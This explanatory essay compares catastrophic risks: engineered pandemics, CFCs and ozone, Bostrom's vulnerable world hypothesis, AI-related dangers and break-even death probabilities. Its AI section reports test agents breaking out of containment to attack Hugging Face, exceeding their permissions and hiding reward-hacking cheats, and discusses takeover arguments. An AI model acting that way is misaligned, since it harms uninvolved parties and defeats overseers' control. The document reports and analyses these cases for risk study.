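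Two natural outbreaks show how much a disease's death toll can depend on when patients become infectious. In 2003, each person with SARS infected roughly three others on average before controls began. But patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so isolating them worked, and the outbreak ended with about 8,000 known cases and 774 deaths. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread about as fast at first, but many people passed it on before they had symptoms. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

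People fear that somebody could engineer a pathogen with properties that natural pathogens seldom have together. It is uncertain how far this is possible, because a change that improves one property can damage another, and a designer cannot know how a pathogen will spread among people until it does. Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen caused any past pandemic, though the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute.

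The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-studied case of a group that wanted mass death and tried to cause it with biology. It had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own laboratories and a chief biologist who had been a graduate student in virology. In the early 1990s its members tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known victims. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues later interviewed imprisoned members, and stressed how much laboratory work depends on skills that people learn through practice and cannot get from reading alone. The cult had more success with chemistry. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

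Aum's failure is some comfort, but it is one case. The agents it released do not normally spread from person to person, so even competent work would not have started the growth described above. Skilled people have also caused deaths. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme, and a leak from one of its facilities killed at least 66 people in 1979. An accident may also have released the influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977. It was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

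So far, the people with the skill to cause a pandemic have not wanted to, and Aum Shinrikyo, which might have wanted to, lacked the skill. Cheaper equipment and better advice from AI models could make that skill easier to acquire. Other safeguards do not depend on the skill staying rare. Laboratories can improve containment, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. After a release, the outcome depends on how soon doctors notice, how quickly people change their behaviour and how long a vaccine takes.

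### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were safer by any ordinary standard. They were neither toxic nor flammable and hardly reacted with anything, so manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam as well.

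Their stability was also the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere over several years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms, and each atom then goes through a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine to destroy another. One chlorine atom can remove many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts and could harm crops and plankton.

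The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew, and models predicted only a slow ozone loss of a few per cent. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. The models had left out reactions that make chlorine far more destructive, which take place on ice clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter.

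Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had fully settled the cause of the ozone hole. The original treaty only halved CFC production, but later amendments ended it, and rich countries agreed to help pay for poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for decades.

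In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFCs had not been regulated. They assumed that emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. Ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics collapsed in the 2050s. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer.

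People would probably not have kept increasing their use of CFCs for ninety years while their skin burned, so this is a poor forecast. It does show how much harm the CFCs in ordinary refrigerators and spray cans could have done. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That exceeds the lowest death threshold for a catastrophe, though the deaths would have been spread over generations.

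The ozone hole was a structural harm that arose without anyone misusing CFCs. Each can of deodorant did practically no damage, so policing individuals would have been useless. A collective solution was easier than usual because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and anyone could easily understand a satellite picture of the hole. Monitoring has continued to matter. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Others traced the rise largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

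Luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. He thought that if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, the world could have faced a year-round ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

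In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those that bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, which may run out, and that it cannot uninvent a technology.

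Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the world has little capacity for preventive policing or global governance, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction even if it badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

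| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a danger that nobody recognises in time | The first nuclear test ignites the atmosphere |
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by using a destructive technology first | A nuclear attacker can expect to escape retaliation |
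| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | The climate is far more sensitive to emissions |

The atmosphere example was a real concern at Los Alamos. Scientists there calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen, but they acknowledged in their written analysis that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

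Engineered pathogens would be a Type 1 vulnerability if making them required little enough skill. Nuclear weapons would be Type 2a if a state could strike without being destroyed in return. The dispute over soot affects this case too, because a severe nuclear winter would endanger the attacker even if the enemy could not fire back. CFCs were at first a hidden danger, like Type 0, and became Type 2b once Molina and Rowland had explained the harm they caused.

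### The chance that somebody acts

For Type 1, suppose that *N* actors can each cause a disaster, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. Each then has a probability 1 − *p* of not doing so. If they decide independently, the probability that none does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p*, each actor's yearly chance of acting, is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one actor acts in a given year is 0.1 per cent with ten actors, 9.5 per cent with a thousand and 63 per cent with ten thousand. A thousand actors also reach 63 per cent over a decade, because ten times as many years raises the risk as much as ten times as many actors. To keep the yearly risk from a thousand actors at 0.1 per cent, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to act.

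Actors often don't act independently, because one attack can inspire imitators and one war or ideology can push many actors at once. Such clustering lowers the chance that anyone acts in a given year, if each actor's own probability stays the same. If all thousand act together or not at all, the chance is only 0.01 per cent, but the result would be a thousand attacks. The chance cannot exceed *Np*, here 10 per cent, however the actors influence one another, so the formula's 9.5 per cent is close to the maximum for those values of *N* and *p*.

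The assumption that every actor has the same chance *p* of acting is harder to defend. The first actors to acquire a dangerous technology are usually states with guards, procedures and something to lose, and later ones may have none of these. An average also hides the actors who contribute most to the risk. A single group with a 10 per cent chance of acting contributes about ten times as much risk as a thousand groups with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. For the same reason, the number of people with biology degrees is a poor measure of the danger.

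Aum Shinrikyo made repeated attempts and failed, so a realistic *p* has to multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Failed attempts alert the police and prompt new controls, which should lower *p* for later attackers. Nobody has measured *p* for biological attacks on this scale, and the 1 in 10,000 above is only an illustration.

### Objections to the hypothesis and to mass surveillance

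The hypothesis gives no date, which is a weakness. If civilisation survives another century, a believer can say that the black ball is still in the urn, so it is hard to see what could count against the hypothesis short of a complete end to invention. A technology's danger also depends on what else exists, which the urn metaphor leaves out by giving each technology a fixed colour. A pathogen that would devastate a world without vaccines might cause a manageable outbreak in one that can produce them within weeks. Bostrom partly accepts this. He doubts that halting technology is possible or desirable, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and delaying the most dangerous ones.

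Bostrom's most controversial suggestion is that extreme cases might require mass surveillance. If anyone could destroy a city from a kitchen, punishment would come too late, and somebody would have to stop each attempt before it succeeded. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software detects suspicious activity, and officers intervene at once. He says a sufficiently vulnerable world might need such a system, but does not propose building one now.

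The argument for watching everybody applies to fewer technologies than it may seem to. Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so inspectors can watch a limited number of facilities rather than people's homes. Governments dealt with CFCs by regulating the manufacturers. Watching everybody becomes necessary only if small groups can cause devastation with materials that nobody can control, and if no defence works in time.

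Even then, surveillance would flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that one person in 10 million is planning an attack, or about 800 people worldwide, and that the software wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would still flag about 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every plotter. The officers would need some other way to pick out the plotters, and a plotter who knew how the system worked would try to look ordinary.

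The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts Bostrom's optimism about universal surveillance because, she argues, surveillance would not stop authorities from enforcing laws selectively or making legitimate conduct a crime. The economist Robin Hanson worries about the global government that might accompany it. He argues that competing political systems can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a world government is a single point of failure. Its failure could be an existential catastrophe, since a regime able to watch everyone and stop any plot could also stop any attempt to remove it.

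## Which kind of danger advanced AI poses

Advanced AI already does routine harm. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse, up from 13 in 2024. Some offenders use the faces of real children. The count covers only videos the analysts came across, so the true number is probably higher.

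Like crashes caused by drivers on their phones, these are separate harms that each affect few people, but their yearly total is far less stable. If the count followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 13, its standard deviation would be under 4, so chance cannot explain a rise to 3,440. The most likely explanation is that video generators became better and easier to get for every offender at about the same time, since one release of an AI model can change what millions of people can do.

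It is harder to establish whether AI could also cause a catastrophe. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, developers' tests of their own models, expert opinion and one serious incident in July 2026.

### Help with biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology largely because it lacked practical skill, so it matters whether AI models can supply that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus common in gene therapy. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading mid-2025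 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

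Other results from the trial lean towards a small benefit from AI. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the group with AI succeeded. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data are also consistent with no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

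Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the notebooks and chat records of the trial's participants and found that bad advice was partly to blame for their failures. Some people had taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practice. But of the 60 people with AI who reached one important step, 31 chose the wrong components or method, a choice they could make at a screen. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 went on to succeed.

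According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but no published trial has tested these models with novices in a laboratory. A model's correct answer to a researcher's question doesn't show what a novice would do with it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this claim mixed support. More than nine in ten novices failed, even with unlimited attempts and all the equipment they needed. But five people succeeded with the internet alone, so inexperience did not stop everyone.

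Developers also test their own models against capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stricter safeguards. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made these judgements about its own product, and outsiders can only partly check them.

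There is some real-world evidence of the threat from well-resourced users. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One group wanted to plan experiments that would help a bird flu virus adapt to mammals, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not prove bad intent. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that all the users were scientists outside the United States and that Anthropic banned their accounts.

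Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, told the Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. This makes each capable actor more dangerous but leaves their number, *N* in the formula for the chance that somebody acts, about the same. A model that could guide a novice would raise *N*, perhaps by a very large factor, but the evidence that models can do this is much weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

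Governments are acting before better evidence is available. The United Kingdom, for example, has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

### Cyberattacks and the break-in at Hugging Face

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

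OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The designation therefore concerns what the model could do without safeguards, and does not mean that anyone has used it for a catastrophic attack. The 2025 framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Thousands of deaths would be far below most thresholds for a global catastrophe.

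Earlier OpenAI models had already carried out an actual attack in July. Working as AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test awarded points. The agents got into an outside company's databases, but no harm to ordinary users has come to light.

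Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse in the usual sense. According to a commentary in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, there is also little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. The commentary attributes the attack to their training, which had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, isolated them poorly and switched off safeguards that its commercial products have.

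On that account the break-in was an accident, though that does not excuse OpenAI. It most resembles a laboratory leak, in which researchers deliberately work with something dangerous and fail to contain it. Unlike a faulty brake or an escaped virus, however, the agents look for another way around an obstacle. They broke instructions and hid their cheating because such tactics had worked in training, so blocking one route out of a test may only lead them to another.

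Breakthrough Journal also objects that "misalignment", the usual name for AI behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions, is an incoherent idea, because critics apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions in order to solve a problem. But people can fear both without contradiction, since the first would help somebody misuse the model and the second is a failure of control. The commentary makes a stronger point when it notes that the high-profile incidents all involved models under test, not released products. This is somewhat reassuring for the public, but the incidents also affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test.

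### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which supplied one of the definitions of catastrophe given earlier, is the broadest attempt to compare AI's dangers. It surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

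The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
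|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

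On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column assumes that companies and governments adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, as before | Chance with safeguards |
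|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

False information ranks high alongside weapons because average severity reflects all five levels, and the experts thought it very likely to do at least substantial harm. The category covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, not deliberate propaganda. False information is much less likely than weapons to cause a catastrophe.

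The figures depend heavily on the threshold. A harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any one kind of harm, and those levels describe very different events. A one-day phone outage could qualify through its financial losses alone, so an expert could expect a catastrophe without expecting any deaths. The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, and the results do not show how much of it concerns deaths.

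The research team first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars. They raised it when a pilot test showed that some of the risks already do more damage than that every year, and so would have counted as catastrophes annually. A higher threshold for deaths lowers the estimates sharply. Saeri and colleagues asked about 1 million deaths, and they cite forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million, in which participants put the chance by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The higher threshold probably explains much of the gap, but the tournaments also had different participants.

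The team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other panellists volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks, and experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

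The panel's estimates also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. If somebody used AI to make a biological weapon, that one event would fall under both of the top two risks. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. Because they overlap, the panel's numbers show only that the chance is at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for the largest single risk, and not how much higher it is.

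The panel was therefore worried about both sudden events, such as an attack, and slow changes, such as the concentration of power. There are three positions in the wider debate on which of these matters more.

### Sudden catastrophe from very capable systems

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two of the positions and calls the older one "decisive", because its defenders expect a single abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The best known of them are Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their argument has three steps.

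The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be far more capable than any human and still pursue a goal that takes no account of people. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to acquire resources. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The third is that nothing would stop such a system once it had begun, because modern economies, power grids and communications are closely connected, and each resource it gained would make the next easier to take.

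The great strength of this argument is that it would apply even if everyone who used AI had good intentions. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the second step some support, because the agents tried to get something they had no permission to take when it could help them with a task. The break-in doesn't support the third step, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and OpenAI moved to contain the agents soon after it traced the attack to them.

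Critics also doubt the accounts of how a machine would kill everyone. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the world has too few nuclear warheads for AI to cause extinction with them, but that AI could plausibly overheat the planet by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. Breakthrough Journal asks why a system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't simply make more warheads. Defenders can reply that a beginner knows a chess champion will win without knowing which moves the champion will play. That is partly fair, but an AI, unlike a chess champion, would have to build factories, which takes time and is hard to hide.

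The second step would look less likely if evidence showed that highly capable systems stay within their permissions even when exceeding them would help with a task. Testers would have to rule out that the systems behaved well only because they could detect a test. The third step would look wrong if people worked for years with systems more capable than themselves, gave them wide access, and could still correct or shut them down.

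### Many smaller harms that add up

The second position is that AI could destroy a civilisation without any decisive moment. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms together weaken a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The process has four stages. It begins with local disturbances, such as an error in one AI model or a wave of convincing fake videos. These spread along the connections between systems, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. They then amplify one another. For example, people who no longer trust the news may not believe official advice during a cyberattack, which makes the attack more damaging. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

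Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments struggling at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

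Suppose that AI does 10 units of damage to a society's institutions each year, and that the society repairs half of all existing damage before the next year's arrives. The damage levels off at 10 / 0.5, or 20 units. If the society repairs only a tenth each year, the damage levels off at 10 / 0.1, or 100 units. The second society is much worse off, but it doesn't collapse. It would collapse only if the damage also weakened its ability to repair itself, for example by discrediting the courts, journalists and scientists who would normally correct mistakes. Beyond a certain point, the same 10 units a year would push the damage up without limit.

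One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt every other. This is good evidence that damage can spread widely, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and aid. The trigger in the 2040 scenario is also a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show that a small shock would be enough.

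Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the theory is complicated but considers the complexity realistic, and calls for computer simulations and for monitoring early warning signs. The theory will remain hard to test until somebody identifies such signs and shows that they predict anything.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots. Every post in a social media feed can be acceptable while the feed narrows what a person sees. The paper suggests that a chatbot could do this more effectively, because it writes each reply for one person, can remember what that person has confided, and may advise the same person on work, love and money.

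Li and colleagues' main example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a personal conflict. The chatbot agrees too readily, so the user returns and reveals more. The company behind the chatbot could then use those details to steer the user towards an undisclosed purpose. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time might find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues argue that safety tests miss such harms because the tests focus on dangerous answers and dramatic events, and that researchers should follow users over time.

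The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Li and colleagues cite one experiment in which three weeks with a flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their real-life interactions. In another experiment, which lasted four weeks, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. Surveys of teenagers and phones have the same problem. Li and colleagues say they are proposing mechanisms to investigate, not proving harm. Even if all the mechanisms are real, they would show only that many individuals' judgement gets worse, which supports the early stages of Kasirzadeh's account but not the collapse of a civilisation.

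*Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likens AI more to a nuclear winter than to a nuclear war. Just as the death toll from a nuclear famine would depend on trade and government, the harm from AI might depend less on any one system than on how well societies cope with the disruption.

The accumulative position would become less plausible if AI spread widely for a decade or more while societies kept recovering from blackouts, market crashes and disputed elections as fast as before. Falling trust or slower recovery would not be enough to confirm it, because both have many other possible causes.

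### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs a special theory of catastrophe. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human direction.

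Their main evidence is how slowly institutions adopt AI where mistakes are costly. Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use software to predict crime, claims and abuse. Most of it still relies on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and almost none of it uses modern AI. A major reason is safety, since complex models are harder to check before use. If this pattern holds, society will have time to notice and correct problems, as it has with phones.

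Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. They think it amplifies existing dangers, such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that governments have neglected those dangers for years. Their practical advice therefore does not depend on predicting what AI will become. Better disease surveillance, for instance, helps against a virus whether it comes from a market, a laboratory or a terrorist who used a chatbot.

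In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that institutions adopt AI slowly and that benchmark scores can exaggerate its usefulness, but still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. A more specific weakness in their argument is that slow adoption protects people only from harm that careful institutions might do, and criminals do not wait for a safety review. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a developer's test, before any hospital or court had to decide whether to trust them.

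The normal-technology position includes a testable prediction. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expects that until at least 2029 AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable where reliability is essential. The prediction would be wrong if AI were safely running critical systems without human backup before then. Kapoor wrote the article with forecasters who expect much faster progress, and both sides agree that AI should not control critical systems by itself and that independent auditors should examine it.

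The position would also be weaker if AI gave attackers a lasting advantage that ordinary defences could not match. The Hugging Face break-in is an early test of this. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it was a familiar kind of security failure, and better isolation and the usual safeguards should prevent most others like it. The case for expecting a sudden catastrophe will become stronger if more capable models keep escaping from better-secured tests.

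## Comparing routine deaths with a rare catastrophe

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on its break-even probability, the yearly probability at which its expected deaths would equal those from a routine harm.

### The break-even probability

Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally likely to die, such an event before then would kill at least five-ninths of the people in any country. In the United States, with about 330 million people, that means roughly 183 million deaths.

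NHTSA counted 437 phone-related deaths in 2024. Dividing that by 183 million gives 2.4 in a million. If the annual chance of a global catastrophe is higher than that, the expected American deaths from catastrophe exceed the recorded deaths from phones. The table repeats the division for other counts, including the upper end of the range given earlier for phone deaths and a projection for 2025 from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

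| Routine harm | American deaths a year | Break-even probability a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-related crashes, police count | 437 | 1 in 420,000 |
| Phone-related crashes, upper estimate | 2,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| All road crashes, 2025 projection | 36,640 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All road crashes, 2024 | 39,254 | 1 in 4,700 |

A catastrophe would outweigh the recorded phone deaths if its chance of happening over a century were above about 1 in 4,200. It would outweigh all road deaths if the chance were above about 2 per cent, which is ninety times as high. Many people would accept the lower figure as plausible but hesitate at the higher one.

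The calculation counts only deaths. It leaves out injuries and any harm to privacy or mental health, so it understates what phones cost.

### Ord's estimates and the risk to one American

Shulman and Thornley take the probability of catastrophe mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* estimates the risks to humanity over the next hundred years. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent, the product of a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that such AI leads to an existential catastrophe. He puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent.

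If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, this comes to 1.85 per cent a decade. Five-ninths of that is 1.03 per cent. Because some people will die of other causes first, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

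Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite equal 0.124 per cent of Americans per decade, which makes it closer to eight times. The next table shows the expected deaths implied by Ord's figures, assuming that each event would kill exactly five-ninths of Americans.

| Cause | Chance per century | Chance per year | Expected American deaths a year |
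|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1 in 950 | 193,000 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 1 in 1,950 | 94,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 1 in 3,300 | 56,000 |
| Any of the three | 17% | 1 in 535 | 343,000 |

On these numbers, even the smallest of the three risks outweighs all American road deaths. But the figures for AI and pandemics cover only existential catastrophes, while the figure for nuclear war covers any full-scale war. Shulman and Thornley assume such a war would kill 5 billion people, an estimate that depends on the unresolved dispute over soot and famine. Ord's figure for an *existential* nuclear catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent.

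The AI figure may be too high for this purpose because it includes takeovers that most people would survive. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic figure may be too low, because it leaves out pandemics from which civilisation would recover.

If the combined probability is a tenth of Ord's estimate, the expected deaths fall to about 34,000 a year, slightly fewer than die on the roads. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, estimated a yearly chance of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to an American–Russian war. If such a war killed 5 billion people, the low figure would mean 37,000 expected American deaths a year and the high one more than 900,000. The comparison with phone deaths is much more robust, because Ord's total would have to be almost 800 times too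 high for the expected deaths to fall to the number of recorded phone deaths.

### Why the larger risk need not come first

In an online chat hosted by the *Washington Post*, a reader who thought cars were more likely than terrorists to kill him asked the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner whether the government should therefore ban cars. Posner replied that the conclusion would follow if the premise were correct, but asked how the reader could know that it was. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) complained that he had abandoned the cost-benefit methods that made him famous.

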